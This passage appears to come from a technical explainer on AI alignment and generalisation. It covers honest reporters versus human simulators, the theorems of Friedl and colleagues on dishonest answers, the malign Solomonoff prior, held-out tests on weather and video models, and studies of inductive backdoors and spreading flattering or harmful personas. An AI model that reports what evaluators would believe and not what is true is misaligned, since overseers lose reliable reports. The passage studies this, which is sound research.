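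To illustrate the possible results, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human checker each reason with a network of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The checker might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". An honest reporter translates from the predictor's variables to the checker's. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and answers with the checker's category that contains that point.

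A human simulator uses much less of the predictor. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. It does this without any desire to please or deceive. On simple cases, where people's conclusions are right, it gives the same answers as the honest reporter and so gets the same score. If a thief takes the diamond but the video still shows it in place, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

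Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose a trusted operator attacks the camera herself and labels the results, so that the labels include thefts that would fool an observer. A person might be able to think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits the ninth, while an observer checks the 12th, 17th and 90th and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied this observer would lose points for missing the theft. A reporter that copied an observer who checks all 100 would get these cases right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

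### Counting the bits

A simplicity prior favours whichever adds fewer bits to the predictor, the honest reporter or the human simulator. Suppose, using invented figures, that the honest reporter's dictionary takes 5,000 bits. The predictor had to predict people's behaviour, so it already contains a good model of how a person would judge a video. The human simulator only needs to find that model and output its result, which takes 200 bits. The simulator is therefore 4,800 bits shorter, and the prior favours it by a factor of 2⁴⁸⁰⁰.

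The ranking reverses if the predictor has never had to model people, perhaps because its data came from an unattended machine. The simulator then has to include a model of the person checking the answers. If that model takes 50,000 bits, the simulator is 50,200 bits long, which is 45,200 more than the honest reporter.

The simulator can again become shorter than the dictionary if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones. The simulator's length depends on how complicated people are, not on the predictor, but the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more complicated. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room when the predictor works with rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step down adds a layer to the translation.

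| Predictor | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already models people | 5,000 bits | 200 bits | Simulator, by 4,800 |
| Does not model people | 5,000 bits | 50,200 bits | Honest reporter, by 45,200 |
| Does not model people and has very unfamiliar concepts | 80,000 bits | 50,200 bits | Simulator, by 29,800 |

Asking for the simplest reporter can be reasonable or counterproductive, and developers can't tell which without knowing a lot about the predictor's internals.

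Mistakes in the labels shift the balance further. Suppose people mislabel 2% of the training cases, always in ways that follow from how they judge videos. The simulator reproduces these labels exactly. The honest reporter gets them wrong, so a complete description of the labels has to list them as exceptions. If e is the error rate, the list costs about

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per label, which comes to 141 bits per 1,000 labels when e is 0.02. At that rate, the honest reporter's lead of 45,200 bits in the second row is gone after about 320,000 labels. Christiano reached the same conclusion in general terms: if trainers keep collecting labels with predictable mistakes and do nothing to correct for them, training will eventually settle on the simulator however strong the initial preference for honesty.

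Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, don't have this effect, because neither reporter can predict them. A single recurring mistake doesn't necessarily favour the full simulator either. If people go wrong only when someone holds up a photograph of the diamond, the rule "answer honestly, except about photographs" may take only a few hundred extra bits. The worst case for honesty is when people make many different mistakes that have a common source in human judgement.

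### Is honest answering the simpler rule?

Many machine-learning researchers expect training to favor honest answers, because they think "answer as well as you can" is a simpler rule than "predict what this person would say". On this view, the predictor has already computed what is happening, so the natural way to answer a question about it is to use that result. After years of conversations, Christiano had the impression that a large share of the researchers who are optimistic about alignment rely on some version of this argument. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible, because a simulator built from scratch needs a person's concepts and all the connections between them, while an honest reporter only needs to identify each concept in the predictor.

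Christiano had several reasons to doubt it. Two appear in the bit count, namely that the predictor may already model people and that the labels may contain predictable mistakes. Another would apply even with perfect labels and a predictor that had no other need to model people. The person and the predictor divide up the world differently, and something has to connect the two. Let s stand for a state of the world in the person's terms and s′ for a state in the predictor's terms. Write c for the correct dictionary from s′ to s. The two ways to answer a question q about a video are then

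- honest reporter: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | video)))
- human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | video)).

The honest reporter uses c to translate the predictor's beliefs about the state, P′(s′ | video). The simulator doesn't need c, because it goes straight from the video to the beliefs a person would form, P(s | video). Suppose one state has a real cat in the room and another has a hacked camera that shows a cat. The correct translations of these states differ, but the video is the same in both, so the simulator translates both as a real cat.

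Christiano thought it plausible that c takes more bits than the person's way of interpreting videos, but he wasn't very confident, and noted that the two descriptions might share enough structure for c to take few bits. Given the second row of the table, neither side can win this argument in general, because whether c takes more bits depends on the predictor.

### Penalties for bad reporters

If simplicity alone doesn't reliably select the honest reporter, developers could also penalise another feature of the simulator, such as its computation time. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole train of thought from the video, even to answer one small question. An honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done, so a penalty on slow answers seems to favour it.

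Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which simulating a person is faster than reporting honestly. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the answer to a simple question may be spread over many of them, and the honest reporter needs time to read them all. If the training cases are fairly easy for people to interpret, imitating a person takes a fixed and modest amount of work, so the simulator is faster when the predictor is large enough. They consider this counterexample weaker than most, because training cases that are hard enough to interpret might restore the honest reporter's advantage, but they leave the search for such cases open.

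Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of ideas among 197 proposals from a contest in early 2022. One was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might steal the diamond in a series of thefts, raising a screen that shows it undisturbed, twice as fast each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth the screen rises between two frames. An honest reporter answers every time that the diamond is gone. A human simulator gives that answer nine times, then answers that the diamond is safe after a tiny change in the world.

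To apply this penalty, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The Alignment Research Center points out that the two changes can differ in size. If the predictor stored its knowledge as a list of sentences, inserting "not" would barely change the list but would greatly change what it represents. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly and would be penalized for it. Both counterexamples describe possible predictors with which the penalty would fail. They don't show that it fails with real networks, but they are a problem for developers who don't know what kind of predictor they have.

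### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove two general results about training of this kind. In their setting, an evaluator scores each answer 1 if it matches her best guess and 0 otherwise. A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if it gets the highest possible expected score in each of them. An answer is honest if it is the value that the system itself considers most probable, so an honest answer can still be false.

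According to Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable system is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, because predicting the evaluator's verdict earns the highest score. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The theorem describes the limiting case of the mislabelled videos above. If training requires the best possible score, any learnable mistake rules out honesty, whereas in the bit count a system could stay honest for a few hundred thousand labels.

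Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another, it may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. For example, engineers might train a system to judge whether code is correct, using only code that they can judge perfectly. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineers' opinion get the same score in training. The two predictions differ when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find.

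Both theorems assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the dictionary problem. They also consider only questions about the value of a variable, which the system answers with a single best guess. Theorem 5.1 further requires that the system's answers affect the world only through its score, and that the best way to answer depends on the situation. Even then, it holds only for almost all environments. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these conditions, because its proof only has to show that a capable simulator exists and gets the maximum score in training.

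Theorem 5.2 therefore depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Once training may return any system with a perfect score, and a simulator has one, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. So a method can avoid the theorem's conclusion if its developers have good reason to think that it favours honest systems, for example because it takes account of the network's internal workings as well as its answers.

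### Which functions gradient descent prefers

Real training favors some functions over others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports experiments on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ ways to assign outputs to them. The researchers set the network's parameters at random and recorded which function resulted. If every function had been equally likely, each would have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and practically no function would have turned up twice.

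Some functions were far more probable than others, and all the highly probable ones were simple. True description length is impossible to compute in general, so the researchers measured simplicity by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string of outputs contains many repeated patterns. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had very little effect on the overall pattern. When the researchers trained the network to compute a particular function, its errors on unseen inputs increased with the function's complexity.

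*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents several lines of evidence for the same bias in networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, including direct calculations for the simplest networks. It also shows that the bias can disappear in a network's chaotic regime, where a tiny change in the input can completely change the output. The paper proves that in the extreme of this regime, random parameters make all functions equally likely. This is the uniform average in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, under which training data carry no information about other inputs. The bias towards simple functions therefore depends on particular features of a network, and developers could in principle remove it by changing them.

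These results are evidence against any claim that training picks at random among the functions that fit, but they give much less reason to expect an honest reporter. The experiments measure the complexity of a table of 128 outputs, computed by a network that starts with random parameters. A reporter instead starts from a large trained predictor, and the bit count showed how much depends on what that predictor already contains.

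Christiano has suggested treating gradient descent roughly as a search for parameters that fit the labels and stay close to their starting values. On that approximation, training produces whichever reporter requires the smaller change to the existing network. If the predictor already computes what a person would say, connecting that result to the output might be the smaller change.

So a preference for simple functions may well make the result of training more predictable than Theorem 5.2 allows, without making it honest. Developers who don't know which reporter is simpler in their own network are still in the position Friedl and colleagues describe. Experiments on small networks can't settle the matter. Fine-tuning large models and examining their answers to other kinds of question gives better evidence.

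### Reasoners inside the simplest program

According to a separate argument, a simplicity prior could go wrong even in its ideal form, with unlimited computing power. The Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction, gives every possible program of length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, regardless of how long it takes to run. The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs that print it. In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior may be malign, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands the argument.

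Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates our whole universe and then picks out that person's keyboard. The laws of physics may be short, but locating one keyboard takes many bits. Another program simulates a different, very simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings work out that people elsewhere use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and that a short program could read its output from a particular place in their own universe. They simulate the person at the keyboard and write accurate predictions in that place, which keeps the program's weight high. When a decision comes along that they want to influence, they write a false prediction.

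Xu estimates that a program of about 16 bytes could specify the Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a place to read the output. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such universes. By comparison, Xu estimates that describing the circumstances of an important decision made with the prior might take a million bytes.

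The beings also gain by concentrating on cases they care about. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 matters. Nobody has measured either quantity, but on these guesses, ignoring the other cases gains the beings a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or about 30 to 40 bits.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns bad need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because it contains no instruction to turn bad. It specifies only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the strategy belongs to beings who arise there. Xu also argues that beings with different aims might not cancel each other out, because the weights fall so steeply with program length that one simple universe might dominate, and because few universes would contain beings who care about the same decision.

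The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more technical difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can at most simulate people who use a computable approximation of it. But a practical approximation has to favour programs that finish quickly, and a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is extremely slow. If the approximation also runs the beings' own program, they have to simulate themselves from the inside, which always lags behind real time, so they see which prediction somebody will read too late to write it.

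Someone replied in the discussion there that the beings may not need a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government. That seems right, but nostalgebraist had already noted that guessing where somebody will read a prediction is much easier than working out, far in advance, which false prediction would be useful.

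In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes going from rejecting the argument to thinking that it has no obvious logical flaw. The change came from considering how many bits it takes to locate the observer. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that its observations come from a computer built to make predictions. It allows for them coming from the inside of a star, so a non-malign hypothesis must use bits to specify where the sensors are. Beings who care only about influencing decisions would look only at places with decision-makers, so they would already have most of that information.

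Still, Wyeth lists many conditions that the other universe must meet. It has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing universes they can't reach in any ordinary way. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) holds that a more general argument works without the Solomonoff prior. If so, objections that depend on the prior being impossible to compute may not settle the matter.

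The literal scenario has little to do with a neural network, which performs a limited amount of computation for each answer and can't run a universe. For similar reasons, a commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a version of the prior that limits each program's length and running time. This method is still guaranteed to lose, over its whole lifetime, at most about K bits more than any fast predictor that takes K bits to describe. Another commenter replied that such a guarantee limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If K is 5,000, the method could give what actually happens a one-in-a-million chance on 250 occasions, since each adds about 20 bits to the loss. Those occasions could all fall on the 250 most important decisions.

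## Holding back a whole kind of question

To find out how a particular network will extend what it has learned, an evaluator can choose a kind of question she already has answers to, keep every example of it out of training, and then test the model on it. This gives her more direct evidence than arguments about simplicity, which don't settle the matter. The hospital in the earlier example could train a model on adults alone and test it on past child patients, whose diagnoses it already has on file.

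### Running the test

The held-back kind of question has to stay out of the training data and out of every decision that shapes the model. Developers usually train several versions and keep the one that scores best on a set of validation questions. If that set includes questions about children, they will tend to keep a version that works on children.

A model can also learn the answers to held-back questions from closely related questions left in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, kept strong cyclones out of a weather model's training data. They removed every six-hourly snapshot of the atmosphere that contained such a storm and the two snapshots before it. Part of the training had the model predict two steps ahead, so the correct prediction from an earlier snapshot would have included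 the storm.

A held-back kind of question can provide only one valid test. If developers see the model fail on questions about children and adjust it until it passes, they have tuned it on that kind of question, and the evaluator needs to hold back a new one.

The main obstacle is the cost of training. Sun and colleagues trained 25 models, each of which took about a week on four high-end graphics processors. They couldn't save money by starting from a finished model, because it would already have been trained on the storms. With large language models, researchers usually hold back a kind of question only from fine-tuning. This measures how the effects of fine-tuning spread, but the original training may have covered that kind of question thoroughly.

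### Which kind to hold back

Evaluators can divide their questions in several ways, and each imitates a different gap between the test and later use.

| Split by | Example | What it imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Train on weather up to 2017, test on 2020 | Forecasting | Most days in 2020 resemble earlier ones |
| Difficulty | Train on cases any doctor can diagnose, test on cases that needed a specialist | Questions beyond the people who check the answers | Somebody still managed to answer the hard cases |
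| Domain | Train on images from four types of camera, test on a fifth | A new place, population or topic | The new domain may be closer to the old ones than it looks |
| Physical range | Train on weak storms, test on strong ones | Conditions more extreme than any on record | Different mechanisms may operate at the extremes |

Splits by difficulty matter most to someone worried about human simulators, because they can separate what is true from what sounds true. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, put a split of this kind into a prompt. Their examples were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths or common misconceptions. One true claim was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true gets every example right and most of the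 test wrong. The models' accuracy on the test rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily. (Researchers also train truth probes on easy questions and test them on hard ones.)

### Separating difficulty from failure to generalise

Suppose the hospital's adult-only model gets 95% of adult cases right but only 70% of children's cases. What it learned from adults may not have carried over, or children may be harder to diagnose. To find out, the hospital trains a second model in the same way but with some children included, then tests both models on the same new children. If the second model scores 74%, leaving children out of training accounts for only 4 points of the 25-point drop, and most of the drop is because children are harder to diagnose. If it scores 94%, leaving them out accounts for 24 points.

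The second model has also had more training data, which might explain part of its lead. The hospital can check this by removing adults at random from the second model's training set until it is the same size as the adult-only set. It should also train several copies of each model, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. If the model trained with children also does badly, the comparison provides little evidence about generalisation, because there was hardly any skill to carry over.

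### Equal scores, different models

Luck can matter a great deal outside the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally on ordinary held-out data. They used stress tests, whose inputs are chosen to probe a particular behaviour, to look for differences between such models.

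Fifty image classifiers differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and other random choices in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Pixelation made the task harder for every classifier and revealed differences between them that the ordinary test had missed.

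D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs. The models differed only in their random initialization for fine-tuning. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types in the training data, but behaved quite differently on images from a fifth.

Choosing the model that scores best on data like its training data may hardly help on other kinds of data. For 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, rankings on British patients, who resembled the training population, had a correlation of only 0.135 with rankings on other patients.

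Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D.

The early growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early case counts can't distinguish the two epidemics, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and less than 5% at the peak of the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help much, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would, because it measures D.

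Wen and colleagues found comparable differences within a single training run. One of their prompts gives three arithmetic questions whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. On such tests, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable. An evaluator should therefore run a held-back test on the exact version that people will use, since a result from a related model, or from the same model a week earlier, may not apply.

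### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Sun and colleagues used the full design, with controls, on the weather model FourCastNet. They trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. From one version of the training data, they left out every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. From a control version, they left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.

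The test consisted of 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. Models trained on the full data or the control data forecast their development fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models that had seen no strong cyclones forecast normal strengthening for about a day. Then, as the pressure neared 988 hPa, the strengthening slowed sharply, and the forecasts barely got below 980 hPa. If the forecast started after the pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these models predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

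This failure did not show up in the ordinary scores. The models trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the strongest cyclones about as well, because much larger-scale winds steer a storm. A forecaster who relied on one of these models would have seen a confident prediction of a moderate storm when a strong one was coming.

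Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data one ocean at a time. Models trained without the western Pacific ones still forecast many storms there well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms tested, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. Removing the North Atlantic's strong cyclones gave a similar result. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly include location, so the models could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

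Training on storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The data without strong cyclones still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so the model had seen pressures that low. But tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, while mid-latitude storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Whether a storm was a new kind for the model depended more on its mechanism than on its pressure or location.

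Good forecasts didn't require correct physics either. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inward nearly balances the effects of the air's rotation around the storm and of the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and training on all storms didn't help. The model seems to have learned how strong cyclones behave without learning one of the main rules that govern them.

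The experiment covers one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expected other weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they called for separate tests on heat waves and other extremes.

### Forecasts of broken records

Later studies covered more models and more kinds of weather but used a weaker form of the test, evaluating finished models on weather that broke local records without removing anything from training. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined records for each place and month using data from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, along with tens of thousands for cold and wind. Across all days, three leading AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, but on record-breaking cases the physics-based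 forecast had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft ceiling.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute what this proves. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast, and most models of this type are trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast by squared error is 38°C. When the record is broken, the temperature averages about 41°C, so this forecast is about 3°C too low on average. When the record is beaten by more than 2°C, the forecast is on average 4.7°C too low. Errors can therefore grow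 with the margin even when a model makes the best possible forecast by squared error.

Because picking cases by their outcome can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also compared cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. The physics-based forecast still did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was still unfair, because an average and a single physical simulation are different types of forecast. They compared ensembles instead, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. Over land in 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to about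 the same level, but WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores for extreme heat.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one and got similar results for heat and cold but mixed results for wind. They give several reasons for caution. In two-day forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from cases where no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases remained at the most extreme heat threshold. When they reran the comparison of single forecasts, the ranking for temperature records reversed if they treated a different reconstruction of the weather as the truth.

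*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. The review excluded preprints, so it didn't cover the new ensemble results. For heat at least, those results seem to be the better guide to current models.

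They don't overturn the cyclone experiment, though. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions that a global model has seen elsewhere. A temperature that would break the record in London is unremarkable in Delhi. Testing a model on local records is therefore closer to removing cyclones from one ocean than from every ocean. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case in which one AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions.

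Cyclone strength remains difficult to predict even for models trained on strong cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds early in its forecasts. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, so part of this error may come from the model's training data.

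### Video models and physical laws

A held-back test is much easier to run in simulated physics, because the simulator supplies the correct answer for any speed or size. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simple two-dimensional scenes in which objects moved and collided according to classical mechanics. Each model received the first few frames and predicted the rest.

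The predictions were almost perfect within the range of the training data. They improved on new combinations of familiar objects and events as the training data and models grew. Larger models and more data didn't fix the errors outside the training range, where the models seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general law. When examples conflicted, the models matched colour first, then size, then speed and finally shape, although colour has no effect on how an object moves.

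In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large pretrained video model on a fairly small number of simulated videos of falling objects. Its predictions of falls improved a good deal, but it still had trouble generalising beyond the conditions in those videos. Both studies used models that are now old, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current video models would do.

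A more recent rainfall generator, described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), did reach beyond its training range. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the opening hours of each withheld storm and a setting for extreme storms, the generator produced many sequences in the excluded range. But its task was easier than a forecaster's because it only had to produce storms of the right sort, whereas Kang and colleagues checked whether each object went where the laws of motion would take it.

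### Weird generalisation

Fine-tuning can also change answers to questions that seem unrelated to the training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model adopted his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

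A test on held-back bird names would have missed this, because the model could name every new bird as its trainers wanted. An evaluator can find the change only by asking about subjects she had no reason to connect with birds.

One explanation is that the model learned the simpler of two rules that fit the bird data: "answer as people did in the nineteenth century" and "use old names for birds, and otherwise answer as before". The model had been trained on plenty of old text, so it probably already represented the period. The broad rule only has to refer to that representation, while the narrow one also has to distinguish birds from everything else, so the broad rule may well have the shorter description.

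Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, give a similar explanation for why some fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. They propose that such training shifts a single internal variable, the model's character, which then affects answers on every topic. They fine-tuned two models on advice about one subject, such as health or car maintenance, written in the voice of an evil character. This produced much more harmful behaviour on other subjects than fine-tuning on advice that was merely wrong. The evil-character models kept almost all of their general knowledge, so the harmful behaviour didn't come from a loss of ability.

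The simplicity account could have explained the opposite result too. The model began with modern answers on nearly every subject, so changing only its bird names might count as the smaller change. Wen and colleagues also found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the state of the network. When they took successive versions from one training run and fine-tuned each on the same insecure computer code, some became more harmful on other subjects and others became slightly safer. An account based only on which rule is simpler for the data would predict the same direction of change each time. Simplicity may still be part of the explanation, but predicting a result from it requires a measure of what each version already represents.

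### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

The amount of spread turns out to be fairly regular, even without a full explanation. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on others. They varied the size of the dataset, the length of training and other settings. If p is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, then approximately

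Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects but vary little between models. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time would then give unsafe answers about home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the repair rate would be about 61%.

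For each of the 14 main pairs of subjects, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all the models. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder. The median share of variation explained was 94% for flattery but 67% for unsafe answers. One exception was OLMo3, whose slope was 0.16 when the training subject was extreme sports and the other subject was medicine, against 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

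Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the line, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned on the training subject. Changing which layers could learn, however, changed the slope of the line. For unsafe answers that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. The data were the same in both cases, which is further evidence that the data alone don't determine how a behaviour generalises.

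An evaluator could use such a line to estimate how a new model will behave on a subject before testing it there. But to draw the line, she first needs results from other models on that subject and a judge who can recognise the behaviour. A judge can recognise unsafe advice about ladders, for example. The line predicts how often a behaviour occurs, not which answers are wrong.

### A held-back kind is still a known kind

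Every such test uses questions that somebody can answer, and the evaluator then has to argue that the questions with unknown answers resemble them. In the cyclone experiment, storms with the same central pressure turned out to be irrelevant, but storms in a different ocean were useful. Meteorologists can explain why because they understand what drives each type of storm. Nobody has a comparable theory of which checkable questions resemble a question about what Alice is thinking.

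An evaluator can hold back several kinds of question, some close to the training data and some far from it, and see how quickly the model's score falls with distance. If the model scores well on all of them, she has more reason to trust it on the next kind. But she can't predict its score on an unknown kind from the trend, because she can't measure how far that kind is from the training data.

Human simulators are even harder to catch, because a simulator of the evaluator passes any held-back test that she can mark correctly. She can catch simulators of less informed people by training on those people's labels and holding back cases that only she can judge, such as diamond thefts she staged herself, but a simulator of the best-informed person available would still pass.

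## Choosing questions that reveal whether the model tracks the state

A model can answer many questions correctly without tracking the state, because the same answer is often right in many different states. An evaluator who knows the rules of the world can look for questions whose answers differ between states. Vafa and colleagues developed such tests in 2024, starting with the example of a guesser that looks nearly perfect on the ordinary test.

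### A guesser that ignores the board

In cumulative Connect-4, for example, two players take turns dropping disks into a vertical grid with seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

The guesser picks one of the seven columns at random and never looks at the board. Suppose each column holds up to 1,000 disks. A column can then contain any number from 0 to 1,000, and it has room in all but one of these 1,001 cases. The share of states in which all seven columns have room is

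(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

In all of these states, any column the guesser picks is legal, so it scores over 99% on legal moves without any information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the legal next moves. But a model can be very close to perfect on single moves and still be far from recovering the rules.

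### Telling two states apart

The tests apply to any world that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a finite list of states, a starting state, a list of symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. In cumulative Connect-4, the symbols are the column numbers. An illegal symbol leads to a dead end.

Two histories in such a world are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that the smallest automaton that fits the rules has one state for each group of equivalent histories. So two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, and for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

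It may take a long continuation to distinguish two states. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards that have the same legal next moves and take at least four moves to tell apart, so a test that checks one move at a time can't separate them.

The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move.

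The boundary can be worked out by hand for a board with two columns, L and R, that each hold two disks. After a single move, L or R, both columns still have room, so the legal next moves are the same. The boundary between these two boards consists of the continuations RR, LRR and RLR, which are legal only after L. Each adds two disks to the right-hand column, which has room for two after L but only one after R. RRL is also legal only after L, but it isn't on the boundary because its first two moves already distinguish the two boards.

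An evaluator can work out a model's own boundary in the same way, from the continuations the model accepts after each history. Models give almost every symbol some small probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. Two scores then compare the model's boundary with the true one:

- Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
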